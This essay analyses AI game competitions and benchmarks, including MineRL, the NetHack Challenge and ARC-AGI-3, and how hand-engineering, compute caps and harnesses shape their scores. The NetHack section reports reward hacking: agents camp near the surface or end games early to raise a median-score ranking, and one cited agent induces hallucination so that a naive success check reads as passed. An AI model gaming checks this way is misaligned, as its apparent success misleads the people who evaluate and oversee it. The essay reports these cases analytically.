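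Requiring open code also does not reveal where a system's knowledge came from, because a company that releases a model's weights need not publish its training data. Outsiders can download a winning system and repeat the test, but they usually cannot repeat the training. MineRL's organisers could repeat both, except for the training of public models such as GPT-2.

### Who can take part, and what it costs in points

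Organisers usually defend limits on computing by arguing that they let more people compete. A team without a data centre has little reason to enter a contest won by whoever trains longest. Guss and colleagues chose their hardware with such teams in mind, and Kaggle goes further by supplying the GPUs for the scored runs. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, by two authors at a university in Hanoi, reports 189 scored runs of up to twelve hours on four GPUs, or as much as 9,000 hours of GPU time. The entry in *Combining LLMs and Genetic Search for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) was developed on one consumer GPU with 4 gigabytes of memory.

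Faisal counts 8,466 teams in the two Kaggle contests of 2026, up from 1,455 in the single contest of 2025. The limits already applied in 2025, so they can't explain the increase on their own. The new games and better open models probably attracted many people.

Limits on the final run don't make the contest equal either, because development remains uncapped. Kanervisto and colleagues mention a MineRL participant who used up an entire compute grant and more. In the ARC contests, a rich team can generate millions of puzzles and train on them for months. The limits do at least stop such a team from also buying a bigger machine for the test.

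The main objection to caps is that they make the winning score understate what AI can do. The 2025 figures support this. NVARC's 24% on ARC-AGI-2 cost about $0.20 per puzzle. At the time, ARC Prize listed 37.6% for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 at $2.20 per puzzle, and 54% for a system by the company Poetiq, built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, at $30. Somebody who followed only the Kaggle contest would have greatly underestimated how well AI could solve the puzzles. The comparison isn't exact, because the commercial systems also used models that no Kaggle entrant could download.

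Comparisons for ARC-AGI-3 often show the effect of the compute cap less clearly. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) separates systems that ran offline on hidden games, with one GPU and nine hours, from systems that played the public games with commercial models and no time limit. Because the groups played different games as well as having different computing limits, the gap in their scores doesn't measure the effect of the cap.

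The cap may also matter less than it did in 2025. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% on the semi-private games, at a cost of $26,000. Tufa Labs' winning entry, submitted two months later, scored ten points higher on the private games with a single GPU in nine hours. Newer commercial models have since scored higher still.

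## Competitions that allow any method

An organiser can also drop the restrictions and let entrants build in whatever they know. If other people attempt the same task by learning alone, the gap in scores should show how much hand-engineering helps. NetHack and Minecraft both had such a competition in 2021, and knowledge of the game helped enormously in each. The size of the benefit is much harder to determine, because the entries also differed in computing, practice and method.

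### The NetHack Challenge

NetHack is a game from 1987 that draws its dungeons in text characters. The player descends about 50 levels, finds an amulet and carries it back to the surface, which players call ascending. The game generates a new dungeon each time, and a character who dies stays dead. Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues (2022) write in *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* that a winning game lasts hundreds of thousands of steps, and that human players often rely on guides written by others.

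According to AIcrowd's *NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge*, entrants could use any method, any outside information and any amount of training. Limits applied only when the organisers tested the finished agent. A game could last at most a million steps or 30 minutes, and the 4,096 games of a final evaluation had to finish within 24 hours. Each game started with a random character, such as a strong Valkyrie or a weak Tourist.

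The organisers ranked entries by the number of games won, then by median in-game score. They divided $20,000 equally among four tracks: the best agent overall, the best that made substantial use of a neural network, the best without one, and the best from an academic or independent team. In *Launching the NetHack Challenge at NeurIPS 2021* (2021), Facebook AI had promised a "showdown" between neural methods and symbolic ones (programs that follow rules written by people).

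Symbolic bots won clearly, taking the top three places overall. The winner, a hand-written bot called AutoAscend, had a median score of 5,300. No agent won any of the more than half a million evaluation games. BotHack had won an older version of NetHack, but *LuckyMera* (2023) attributes this mostly to an exploit that no longer works.

Estimates of the symbolic lead vary. Hambro and colleagues report that AutoAscend's median score was nearly three times that of RAPH, the winner of the neural track. *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus, 2023) puts the lead over neural approaches at more than fourfold. The figures probably differ because the sources count different entries as neural. RAPH used its network only for fighting, when a monster was in view. Hand-written rules controlled exploration, food and equipment, and determined when the network took over.

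KakaoBrain, which came second in the neural track, trained networks to play the whole game. But it designed the set of actions by hand and trained separate networks, with their own shaped rewards, for five of the harder roles. The best agent that learned everything from data, Chaotic Dwarven GPT-5, came third. Much of the neural winner was also written by hand, so comparing the winners of the two tracks understates the gap between writing a NetHack player and training one.

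The organisers' NetHack Challenge report gives some evidence that the symbolic teams did not do better simply because they were better engineers. Both winning symbolic teams had intended to enter the neural track and switched because their hand-written methods scaled better. The symbolic teams also wrote all their own code, often many thousands of lines, while the neural entrants could start from two working sample programs.

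### How AutoAscend played

AutoAscend first converts the screen into a record of the game that includes earlier levels, the contents of bags, which monsters are peaceful and how old each corpse is. A hand-written controller then chooses among eleven strategies, which can interrupt one another. For example, if a monster appears during exploration, the bot starts fighting, and if the character is badly hurt, it switches to emergency healing.

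In combat, the bot considers 34 actions. It can move, strike, shoot or zap a wand in any of eight directions, wait, or write "Elbereth" on the floor, a word that keeps many monsters away. A formula scores each action, and the bot takes the highest-scoring one. The team took its damage calculations from NetHack's code and the players' wiki.

The character follows three rules for managing hunger. It eats fresh, safe corpses until full. If there are none, it eats rations once it is hungry. If it is fainting and has not prayed in the last 500 turns, it prays. The team found these rules especially useful for characters who are poor fighters.

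A learning agent would have trouble discovering the rule about prayer. It would have to nearly starve, happen to pray, survive, and later find out that praying again too soon doesn't work. Like crafting a pickaxe in Minecraft, this sequence is easy to write down but rarely happens in play. Hambro and colleagues similarly attribute the symbolic agents' lead to programmers being able to write a plan such as "find Minetown" directly, whereas an agent that learns by trial and error has to discover it from very infrequent rewards.

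### A score that rewarded staying near the surface

Because nobody won a game, the contest was decided by the tie-break, which was based on the in-game score. This score counts things like kills, gold and depth. It usually goes up with good play, but many entrants found they could raise it without getting any closer to winning. Humans who win score 6.98 million on average, although a win is possible with as little as 12,200.

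The organisers call one such tactic camping. The agent stays on the top levels and kills weak monsters, because going deeper would expose a fragile character to dangerous ones. It can't win this way because the amulet is at the bottom, and it often starves because a character who doesn't explore finds less food. Some agents also ended a game on purpose once they had reached a certain score, which saved evaluation time.

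Both tactics make sense when the median decides the ranking. Suppose an entry's median is 5,000 points. If a Valkyrie already has 8,000, playing on to 80,000 would leave the median unchanged, but getting a Tourist from 800 to 6,000 would help raise it. RAPH showed signs of both tactics, since it rarely left the first level and often stopped early. The organisers chose the median to encourage agents that could play every role. It did push teams to work on their weakest characters, but it gave them little reason to attempt the rest of the dungeon.

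AutoAscend was also far from winning the game. One in 20 of its Valkyries scored over 30,000, and a similar share reached the tenth level, but these were usually different games. When Piterbarg and colleagues ran the bot again, it reached an average depth of 3.1 levels. The contest is good evidence that hand-written rules help with the early game, but it provides almost no evidence about whether a bot that uses them can complete the whole game.

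A learning agent can also find such gaps without anyone intending it. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes an agent whose task was to reach the Oracle, a character deeper in the dungeon. The success check tested only whether the Oracle's symbol appeared next to the agent. The agent learned to make its character hallucinate, which changes how monsters are displayed, until something nearby looked like the Oracle.

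### Minecraft's first diamonds in a MineRL contest

MineRL opened an unrestricted track in 2021, alongside the diamond contest that banned hand-coded behaviour. Entrants saw readable item names and could write any rules they liked, train on any hardware and submit only the finished agent. They could not modify the game, and the organisers scored the agents on maps the entrants had not seen. One of the sample programs was a fixed sequence of actions.

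The organisers' main aim was to attract beginners. Kanervisto and colleagues report that submissions rose from 490 the year before to 1,190 across the two tracks, although the number of teams fell from 95 to 59. They recommend that other contests add an open track but keep the restricted one, with larger prizes for the harder track.

WinOrGoHome won the open track with an average score of 645.55 points and found a diamond in 21 of 100 episodes. No agent had found one in the earlier MineRL contests. The diamonds contributed 215 points to the average, and the earlier milestones, which are worth 547 in total, contributed the other 430. Over 100 episodes, chance variation in the number of diamonds alone gives the score a standard error of about 42 points.

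X3 came second with 442.38. It used a hand-written decision tree for everything except chopping trees, which the agent learned from human recordings. The team also wrote longer actions, such as one that keeps hitting a block until the inventory changes. It reports an iron pickaxe in 70% of runs and a diamond in 10%. (Those rates would imply at least 485 points, so they presumably come from different runs than the official score.)

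### The same teams under two sets of rules

WinOrGoHome and X3 also entered the restricted track, so comparing their results in the two tracks seems to measure directly how much the ban hurt their performance. Four other names appear in both rankings.

| Team | Open track | Restricted, first round | Restricted, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinOrGoHome | 645.55 | 10.55 | 22.97 |
| X3 | 442.38 | 68.12 | 76.97 |
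| zhongguodui | 349.97 | 11.08 | 8.84 |
| MCAgent | 323.82 | 17.70 | not listed |
| xianyu | 79.06 | 16.71 | not listed |
| PA-P | 69.50 | 54.94 | not listed |

In the final, WinOrGoHome's open score was 28 times its restricted score, and X3's was about 6 times. X3 scripted nearly the whole task, while WinOrGoHome's open agent learned all of its behaviour by reinforcement learning. The team that used more hand-engineering therefore gained less, the opposite of what we would expect if hand-engineering explained these ratios. PA-P's ratio, using its first-round score, is 1.3.

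WinOrGoHome gave its agent a good deal of knowledge about Minecraft. The team designed 20 useful actions, blocked some of them when they made no sense, and shaped the rewards to reflect how items depend on one another. But it also trained the agent on about 2.5 billion frames, more than 300 times the 8 million steps that the restricted track allowed. In the restricted track, the team submitted a network that only imitated recordings and never practised in the game. The two entries therefore differ in knowledge, experience and learning algorithm.

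The hand-designed parts and the long training probably reinforced each other. With good actions and rewards, the agent finds iron often enough to benefit from long training. Billions of frames with the restricted track's 64-number actions might have achieved far less, and the hand-designed actions might have achieved little in 8 million steps. Nobody in the contest separated the two effects, which would require training the same algorithm four times, with and without the hand-designed parts at each amount of training.

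The ratios also depend on the restricted score in the denominator. X3's ratio is low largely because its restricted entry was the best in the contest. Because rewards roughly double from one milestone to the next, a ratio of points exaggerates the difference in progress. An agent that gets as far as a wooden pickaxe has 19 points, while one that gets six milestones further, to an iron pickaxe, has 547, about 29 times as many.

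The open track shows that a learning agent could obtain the diamond in 2021, given enough practice and hand-designed actions. The low scores in the restricted track therefore reflect the rules at least as much as the difficulty of Minecraft.

### Changing only the actions

A more recent NetHack experiment holds many more factors constant. In *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026) wrote a library of 78 skills for language models, with names such as "explore", "fight_melee" and "emergency_escape". Each skill is a short program that runs a series of game commands and returns control when it finishes or something unexpected happens. The researchers had 14 models play with the ordinary commands, the skills, or both, without changing the models themselves.

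| Average over 14 models | Commands only | Both | Skills only |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-game score | 83.9 | 291.0 | 318.3 |
| Deepest level | 1.19 | 2.79 | 2.88 |
| Progress towards winning | 0.69% | 1.88% | 1.98% |
| Cost per game | $4.35 | $1.36 | $0.59 |

The skills multiplied the score by 3.8 and cut the cost by 86%. With them, GPT-5 reached the fourth level in 84% of games, compared with 3% with ordinary commands. This is much better evidence of the value of hand-engineering than the MineRL ratios, because the same model made the decisions in every condition. But the comparison measures only the value of the skills, not of all the hand-made software, because the researchers also gave a map memory and an inventory tracker to the models that used only ordinary commands.

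Stronger models may benefit more from skills. Within the Llama family, skills increased the depth reached by a factor of 1.7 for the model with 3 billion parameters and 3.0 for the one with 70 billion. A weak model may not know when to use a skill, and a strong one wastes its knowledge of the game if each decision covers only a single step.

Cupiał and colleagues then trained two small models by reinforcement learning, and the ones with skills gained 7.2 times as much depth on average. Each model got the same number of training updates, but one skill can carry out many game commands, so the models with skills may have seen more of the game in the same number of decisions. As with WinOrGoHome, hand-made actions can provide additional experience, and a cap on decisions doesn't control for that.

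The researchers also removed groups of skills to test how gaps in the library affect agents. The removals generally hurt agents less when they could fall back on ordinary commands. In the full test, agents with both skills and ordinary commands scored about 9% lower on average than agents with skills only, a difference well within the margin of error. Keeping the fallback therefore seems reasonable for a game nobody can anticipate completely.

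### Judges instead of rewards

Both games had a score that a program could compute. MineRL BASALT, the sister contest of 2021, gave entrants four Minecraft tasks described only in words: find a cave, make a waterfall and photograph it, build an animal pen in a village, and build a village house. Entrants got recordings of people doing the tasks but no reward function. Human judges watched pairs of videos and decided which agent had done better, and the organisers turned these judgements into ratings.

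Human judging makes reward hacking of the NetHack kind harder, because a judge can see that an agent has photographed a hillside with no waterfall. If anything, BASALT encourages hand-engineering, because unlike the diamond task it had no list of rewarded milestones, so entrants had to supply the steps themselves.

*Combining Learning from Human Feedback and Knowledge Engineering to Solve Hierarchical Tasks in Minecraft* (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2021) describes the entry by the winning team, KAIROS, which combined trained networks with hand-written rules. The team trained one network to move around by imitating people, and another to recognise what was on screen, such as a cave or a good place for a waterfall, from images that people had labelled. A hand-written state machine, a program that moves between fixed stages when certain conditions hold, decided what the agent should do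 next. For the waterfall, the agent looks for high ground, climbs it, places the water, moves away and takes a picture.

The agent learned to see and to walk, but people wrote its plan. The team could reuse the navigation network and the labelling method for a fifth task, but not the state machine. KAIROS also won the award for the most human-like agent. Judges who only watch videos can't tell whether a program learned its plan or a person wrote it, and a scripted plan may well look purposeful.

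The researchers again used human judges to compare this hybrid with an agent that only imitated people and one that was entirely engineered. The comparison is useful because the same team built all the versions. The recorded human players did much better than any of these agents. BASALT shows that human feedback can train useful parts of an agent, but the first-place entry is weak evidence that feedback can teach an agent the structure of a task.

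### Imitating the winning bot

After the NetHack Challenge, Piterbarg and colleagues asked whether a network could learn AutoAscend's hand-written strategies. They modified the bot to record which strategy produced each action, then had it play about 110,000 games, yielding a dataset of more than 3 billion steps. They trained several networks to predict the bot's actions, and trained some further by reinforcement learning.

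| Player | Median score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier network, imitation only | 403 | 658 |
| The same, told the bot's strategies during training | 614 | 931 |
| Larger network, imitation only | 914 | 1,318 |
| Best network, with strategies and further practice | 972 | 1,551 |
| AutoAscend | 4,918 | 8,556 |

AutoAscend's median score is five times that of the best network, even though that network was trained to imitate the bot. Adding information about the bot's strategies helped the smaller network but made the larger one worse when it was trained only by imitation. The larger network overfitted the recordings, and a version with twice as many parameters did even worse. Training on more games brought diminishing returns, with the mean score levelling off at around 1,000.

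The researchers concluded that scale alone would not close the gap. Their experiments support this for imitation with the networks they used, each trained for 48 hours on one GPU, but don't show that learning in general cannot match the bot. Imitation may be difficult because AutoAscend acts on a precise memory of earlier levels and items, while the network must infer from the screen why the bot suddenly turned round.

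### Learning with fewer hand-made parts

DreamerV3, a general learning algorithm, learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft without any human recordings. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) introduced the algorithm, which trains a network to predict what will happen after each action, then improves its policy using the sequences of events that the network predicts. It used the same settings in Minecraft as in many unrelated tasks.

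DreamerV3's result weakens the idea that hand-written plans were necessary, since nobody told it how to sequence its actions. But the researchers simplified the game. The agent chose from 25 ready-made actions, including separate ones for crafting each item, and blocks broke faster than normal because an agent that acts partly at random rarely holds a button down long enough. It still got rewards for the milestones, and it trained for 100 million steps, 12.5 times the MineRL cap. DreamerV3 could not have entered the restricted track in this form, although the algorithm is much closer to what MineRL's organisers wanted than either of the leading open entries.

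A language model trained on the NetHack wiki already has information that AutoAscend's team had to write into its program. At first this helped very little. BALROG is a set of game tests for language models, and its *NetHack Learning Environment* lists early results in which the best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, averaged 1.57% progress. The scale runs from 0% at the start to 100% for a win. An agent's score is based on the deepest dungeon level and the highest experience level it reaches, and on how often human players who got that far went on to win.

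This measure gives less credit for camping than the in-game score does, but it may overrate an agent that rushes downstairs. People who reach the tenth level have usually collected good equipment on the way. An agent that dives there with its starting sword gets the same percentage, although it will probably die soon.

By 2026, results had improved a lot. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best game on BALROG's leaderboard scored 20.61%, played by GPT-6 Astra, and that the best game by GPT-5.2 with Glyphbox, software built specially for NetHack, scored 12.56%. The paper's own agent, a general coding assistant with a searchable log of past events, reached 25.66% in its best game with GPT-5.6. Since the models differ, this doesn't show that the general software was better than Glyphbox. The best games also come from very different numbers of attempts.

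When the same agent played five games in a row on one dungeon and kept its log, its best result rose to 40.8%. The 2021 contest deliberately excluded this kind of repeated play, which lets an agent remember details of a specific dungeon, such as where the stairs are, as well as learn general lessons from its deaths.

Then, on September 21, 2026, GPT-6 Astra won the game. Kenny (2026), in *An LLM Beat NetHack*, reports that the win came on the model's third attempt, after 37,140 turns on a public server. Astra could consult outside information, including NetHack's source code. Kenny had built Glyphbox that January, convinced that a language model would need a carefully handmade interface to win, but Astra wrote the entire interface itself. In November, *Beating the frontier on NetHack* (Ryan, Khan and Wilson, 2026) also reported wins by the software-testing company Antithesis.

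Under the 2021 ranking, one win in the final evaluation would have beaten every entry. But Astra played as a dwarven Valkyrie, one of the easier characters, and its three attempts are little evidence of how often it would win with a Tourist. It also could not have run on the contest's evaluation machine, which had one GPU with 16 gigabytes of memory. The win shows that a language-model agent can finish NetHack, but it does not show how Astra would compare with AutoAscend's 5,300, which measures the typical result over 4,096 random characters.

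There is no equivalent result for open-ended Minecraft. Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* reports that Astra got further than any other AI system in a 141-hour test, but spent several hours farming potatoes after an exploding monster ended its progress.

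## Limits on the software around a general-purpose model

Glyphbox and the library of 78 NetHack skills are both harnesses, meaning software that supplies a model with prompts, tools and memory and passes its answers to the test. A harness can hold as much hand-written knowledge as a MineRL script, so an organiser who wants to rank models has good reason to restrict it. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, it announced that its official leaderboard would use no harness. By September it was publishing two scores for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%, and most of the difference came from the harness.

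### One prompt and no tools

For the official leaderboard, the foundation's software sends each commercial model the current state of a game as text and receives an action in reply. It uses the model's API, the interface that companies offer to outside programs. *ARC-AGI-3* gives the complete system prompt, the standing instructions that precede the game. In five short sentences, the foundation tells the model that it is playing a game and should try to win, asks for an action, and explains that the model will see its whole reply again on the next turn. The prompt contains no advice on how to explore or plan. The foundation also gives the model no tools, such as a way to run code, though a company may run its own tools behind the API, where outsiders can't see them.

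At launch, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored highest under this rule with 0.50%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 0.40%, GPT-5.4 with 0.20% and Grok-4.20 with 0.10%.

People who build harnesses can report their own scores on ARC Prize's separate *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. The foundation doesn't verify these scores by default, and it warns against reading them as progress towards general intelligence. Two of the foundation's own entries show why. It built as much human knowledge as it could into "Human Intelligence Harness", which scored 95.3% on the public games. It also adapted OpenClaw, an existing piece of agent software, by adding memory and the ability to run code. That entry scored 5.2%, at a cost of $2,912.

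### Two ways of preparing for the test

The foundation wants the official leaderboard to measure how general a finished model is, and *ARC-AGI-3* describes two kinds of preparation that would distort that measurement.

Task-specific overfitting occurs when somebody who knows the public games builds or trains an agent and then scores it on those same games, for example using a harness that contains the rules of one of them. Domain-specific overfitting occurs when developers prepare an agent for ARC-AGI-3 games in general, by training it on similar games or giving it a harness with strategies that suit such games. Advice to click first on small, button-like shapes would count as domain-specific, even if its author had never seen the game being played.

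Hidden games already prevent task-specific overfitting. They do much less to prevent domain-specific overfitting, since the advice about buttons may well help in a hidden game too. The ban on harnesses is therefore mainly a defence against domain-specific overfitting, and only a partial one, because a company can still train its model on lookalike games.

The foundation compares its rule to the way it tests people. Its human testers solve the games without prior knowledge of them, a strategy briefing, or outside tools. On this view, a model that needs such help has not yet matched them.

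Disagreement about what counts as a specially prepared harness began on launch day, when the company Symbolica published results from its own harness. In the Hacker News discussion *Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*, lairv relayed the developers' statement that the harness was not specific to ARC-AGI. François Chollet replied that it was entirely specific to ARC-AGI-3 and told readers to look at its prompts. Another commenter worried that, because the prompts were now public, later models might learn the advice in them from training data. The advice would then help a model running without a harness, and the rule would not prevent this.

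### What the Duke harness test showed

The foundation also had experimental evidence for its rule. It hired researchers to build general harnesses using three public games, ls20, ft09 and vc33, then tested them on the full public set, which the researchers had not been able to see. With the same model, results were either very good or very bad. In a variant of the game TR87, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one built at Duke University. In BP35, it scored 0.0% with or without the harness.

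*ARC-AGI-3* concludes that the way the software presents the games cannot be what holds models back, because Opus 4.6 could play TR87 through the same API once it had the right support. This seems right for TR87, but one game is little evidence for a claim about the format in general.

The second conclusion is that success on games the builders had seen does not carry over to games they had not seen. The test as a whole may well support this, but the two quoted results illustrate it poorly. Neither TR87 nor BP35 was among the three games the researchers worked with, so the harness, as described, carried over almost perfectly to one new game and not at all to another. The Decoder, a news site, instead reported the results as success on a known game and failure on an unfamiliar one.

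Some of the gain from 0% to 97.1% could also have come from the Duke harness giving the model memory, which people take for granted, rather than from strategies written for the games. ARC Prize describes Tufa Labs' later competition entry, in which a model writes and runs Python code in a live session, as similar to the Duke harness. Such a session keeps its variables from one turn to the next, so the model can store what it has worked out. The published comparison doesn't show how much memory and game-specific strategies each contributed.

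### What the official setup threw away

In May 2026 the foundation reviewed 160 replays from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 to find out why the models did so badly. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives their scores on the semi-private games as 0.43% and 0.18%. The analysis prompted OpenAI to examine its newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had officially scored 7.8%.

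OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 29, 2026) traced much of the model's confusion to the test software. OpenAI's models reason in private before they write a reply, and the official setup kept the replies but discarded the private reasoning after every action. For example, the model might work out on one turn that a certain key rotates a piece, and plan its next five moves. If its reply contained only the name of the key, then on the next turn it could see that it had pressed the key but not why, and it would have to work out the game again.

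The setup also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. Most of this text is game grids. A grid of 64 by 64 cells takes 4,096 characters if each cell takes one, so at most about 42 grids fit, and these cover fewer than 42 actions if some actions trigger animations that come as several grids. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the sixth level of vc33 takes about 50 actions. Even a model that played that level as well as a person would lose the messages from the beginning of the level before reaching the end. Losing early messages is especially harmful because later levels build on what the player learned in earlier ones and count for more in the score.

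OpenAI kept Sol's private reasoning in the conversation and, instead of dropping old messages, used compaction, which means summarising a long conversation and continuing from the summary. With these changes, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI gives no separate scores for the two changes, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

Both of these scores come from the 25 public games, so OpenAI's settings raised the score by a factor of about 2.9. Comparing 38.3% with the official 7.8% would give a factor of 4.9, but the official score comes from the semi-private games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3% with an official 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. That comparison can't show which model is better, because the harness and the games differ as well as the model.

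OpenAI has a commercial interest in this argument. Its article ends by recommending that developers use its newer API, which offers both settings, and that readers rely on tests run with those settings. But the argument does not depend on trusting OpenAI's motives, because the two settings contain no hint about ARC-AGI-3, and OpenAI uses them in its ordinary products and trains its models to work with them.

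### How one harness became two

The foundation first defended its approach by arguing that a standard setup, with no company-specific settings, makes comparisons fair. According to The Decoder, however, the official software may have used an older style of API that lacked features Anthropic's API already offered. If so, models had different amounts of memory even though the foundation used the same software for all of them.

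Chollet then made a distinction that was not in the March rule. He said that harnesses made for the benchmark, or containing knowledge of its format, remain off limits, but that companies may use general API settings that they did not develop for ARC-AGI-3 and that they offer to all their customers. He acknowledged that companies would then use different settings, and called this tolerable as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported. The Decoder takes this as an admission that the official score had put OpenAI at a disadvantage.

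In July, the explanatory text on ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* did not mention harnesses. On September 3, ARC Prize published two versions of its results for GPT-6 Astra and announced that it would report both versions from then on. It updated the text accompanying its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* that month to describe both, and by November it had defined them in its testing policy.

The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface. Between turns, a model can keep only the notes it chooses to write. This harness seems to be the earlier official setup under a new name. The Provider Adapter harness uses each company's own features for managing a conversation, such as preserving private reasoning between requests and compacting long histories. The foundation can't read the preserved reasoning, which it calls "opaque" state. By default, the foundation still switches off additional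 tools, including code execution, in both harnesses.

### GPT-6 Astra's scores

The foundation ran Astra on the semi-private games at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much computation the model does before it replies.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
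| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

The 62.7% and the 99.9% come from different levels of effort. At maximum effort in both harnesses, the gap is 35.9 points instead of 37.2. At medium effort it is 59.8 points. (All of these runs cost more than the $10,000 limit in the foundation's testing policy.)

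Raising the thinking effort from medium to maximum added 24.1 points in the Standard harness but only 0.2 in the adapter. The foundation's policy is to run each test once instead of averaging several runs, so the small differences within the adapter column are probably noise. A likely explanation for the contrast is that a model without its earlier reasoning has to work the game out again on every turn, and extra thinking makes it more likely to succeed, while a model that still has its earlier reasoning can continue from there.

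The costs fit this explanation. In the Standard harness, the run at maximum effort cost the least despite the extra thinking, because Astra needed fewer actions and therefore fewer requests. The adapter runs cost even less.

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, notes that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. Constantin concludes that the harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning.

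That conclusion is sound for these runs, but the result also complicates OpenAI's explanation. If the setting switches private reasoning off, the adapter has little of it to preserve. The score must then depend on something else, perhaps compaction, a fuller record of earlier moves, or planning that the model does in its visible replies. It's hard for outsiders to tell which, because the company that designs an adapter doesn't show everything that passes through it.

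Constantin's title goes too far, though. The harness cannot have contributed any knowledge of the hidden games, and a model that couldn't work out their rules would not have scored 99.9% with any adapter. The foundation also found that Astra turned each game's mechanics into logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state, work that the adapter then helped it keep.

### Full marks on the public games

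NVIDIA reports that its agent system, Agentic Variation Operators (AVO), scored 100% on RHAE, the measure that compares an agent's actions with a human baseline. Using an older model, Claude Opus 5, the system completed all 183 levels of the 25 public games in 6,624 actions. NVIDIA had built AVO for a different task, speeding up the low-level programs that run on its chips, and it once ran on that task for seven days without a break. AVO keeps a persistent memory of what it has tried, and a supervisor program redirects the agent when it gets stuck.

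The subtitle of NVIDIA's article describes AVO as raising Opus 5 from a "30% model baseline" to 100%, but NVIDIA warns in the article against reading the numbers that way. The official run used the High reasoning effort setting, while NVIDIA used a different setting and different software. NVIDIA also clarified after publication that its result does not come from either set of hidden games.

The result is weaker evidence about AVO than it seems, because several rather different harnesses reach the ceiling on the public games. Scores on those games can no longer distinguish between them. VISTA, an ARC-AGI-3 harness from which NVIDIA took some of AVO's design, had already completed the same 183 levels with Opus 5, using 7,542 actions. AVO needed about 12% fewer, but NVIDIA says it can't attribute the difference to any one part, since the systems differ in memory, how they show the game to the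 model and much else. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, has a reported score of 99.95% with Opus 5 and a harness that records each move in a log file.

AVO also shows how hard it is to apply the foundation's categories. Its core agent is general-purpose, but its interface to the games was based partly on a harness for ARC-AGI-3, and it was tested on public games. *ARC-AGI-3* defines a harness as overfit to the public games if it is scored on them and was configured by someone who knows them, even if that person didn't mean to use the knowledge. NVIDIA may have gained nothing from such knowledge, but a score on public games can't show whether it did.

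### Did the rule isolate the model?

The March rule can be read as removing human help in order to measure what the model could do on its own. OpenAI interprets it as removing the model's normal memory and then measuring how well the model performed without it.

The strongest evidence for the first reading is how much scores rose while the restriction was in place. The best official score rose from 0.50% in March to 30.2% for Opus 5 in July and 62.7% for Astra in September. Faisal reports that by December Claude Fable 5.2 led the Standard ranking with 81.2%. The foundation did not write better advice for these models, so most of the rise must have come from the companies' side of the API. The lack of memory evidently did not make the games unplayable, and it can't have been the only reason models failed in March.

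OpenAI's experiment is the strongest evidence for the second reading, because the same model played the same games with and without its memory. The later pairs of scores show a similar effect and suggest that it has become more important. The last column below gives the share of the points the model missed in the Standard harness that it recovered with its company's memory features.

| Model | Games | Standard or earlier official harness | With the company's memory features | Missing points recovered |
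|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | 13.3% | 38.3% | 29% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | Semi-private | 62.7% | 98.6% | 96% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Semi-private | 49.8% | 97.5% | 95% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Semi-private | 70.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Semi-private | 81.2% | 97.7% | 88% |

The scores for Argon and GPT-6.2 Astra are from Faisal. The higher score for Fable 5.2 is from ARC Prize's *Results* and is presumably an adapter score, since it is far above the model's Standard score.

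Even with its memory restored, Sol missed most of the available points and scored below the 48% that OpenAI estimates the average human tester would get on the public games. Lack of memory was one of several problems for Sol. It is nearly the only problem left for the models of late 2026, which play almost perfectly when their memory is restored.

So the first reading was more accurate in spring than it is now. Models then couldn't work out the games under any general setup, so a low Standard score reflected a real inability. Today, a Standard score of 50% or 70% mainly shows how well a model manages when it must write down everything it will need later. That skill is useful, since a person who takes over a colleague's work depends on the colleague's notes, but it is much narrower than what the leaderboard was meant to measure.

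The comparison with people also favours the adapter. Under its testing policy, the foundation tries to give people and models the same procedure, so that nobody benefits from extra information or context. Its human testers remembered their earlier moves and the reasons for them, and could keep a plan from one key press to the next. A fair equivalent for the model would let it keep its own thoughts but give it no advice from other people, which is close to what the adapter does.

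The Standard harness is still worth keeping because it separates the leading models, as long as the foundation is clear about what it is ranking them on. The four latest-generation models in the table have Standard scores from 49.8% to 81.2%. Their Adapter scores are all between 97.5% and 100%, too close to full marks to rank them.

### Neither score comes without a harness

*ARC-AGI-3* says that official scores use no harness, but ARC Prize calls its own test software a harness in its documentation. This software accepts either free text that contains the name of an available action or a structured reply with exactly one action, and a click must include two coordinates between 0 and 63. A model that understood the game but kept formatting its clicks wrongly could score badly.

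A language model on its own only continues a piece of text, so somebody has to decide how to turn a coloured grid into text, how much of the game's history to include and when to stop. The foundation shows models a text version of each frame, while its human testers see a picture. Tufa Labs found that its agent did better in the Kaggle contest when it could see images, so the format can affect the score. The instruction that replies carry over to the next turn is itself a very simple design for memory.

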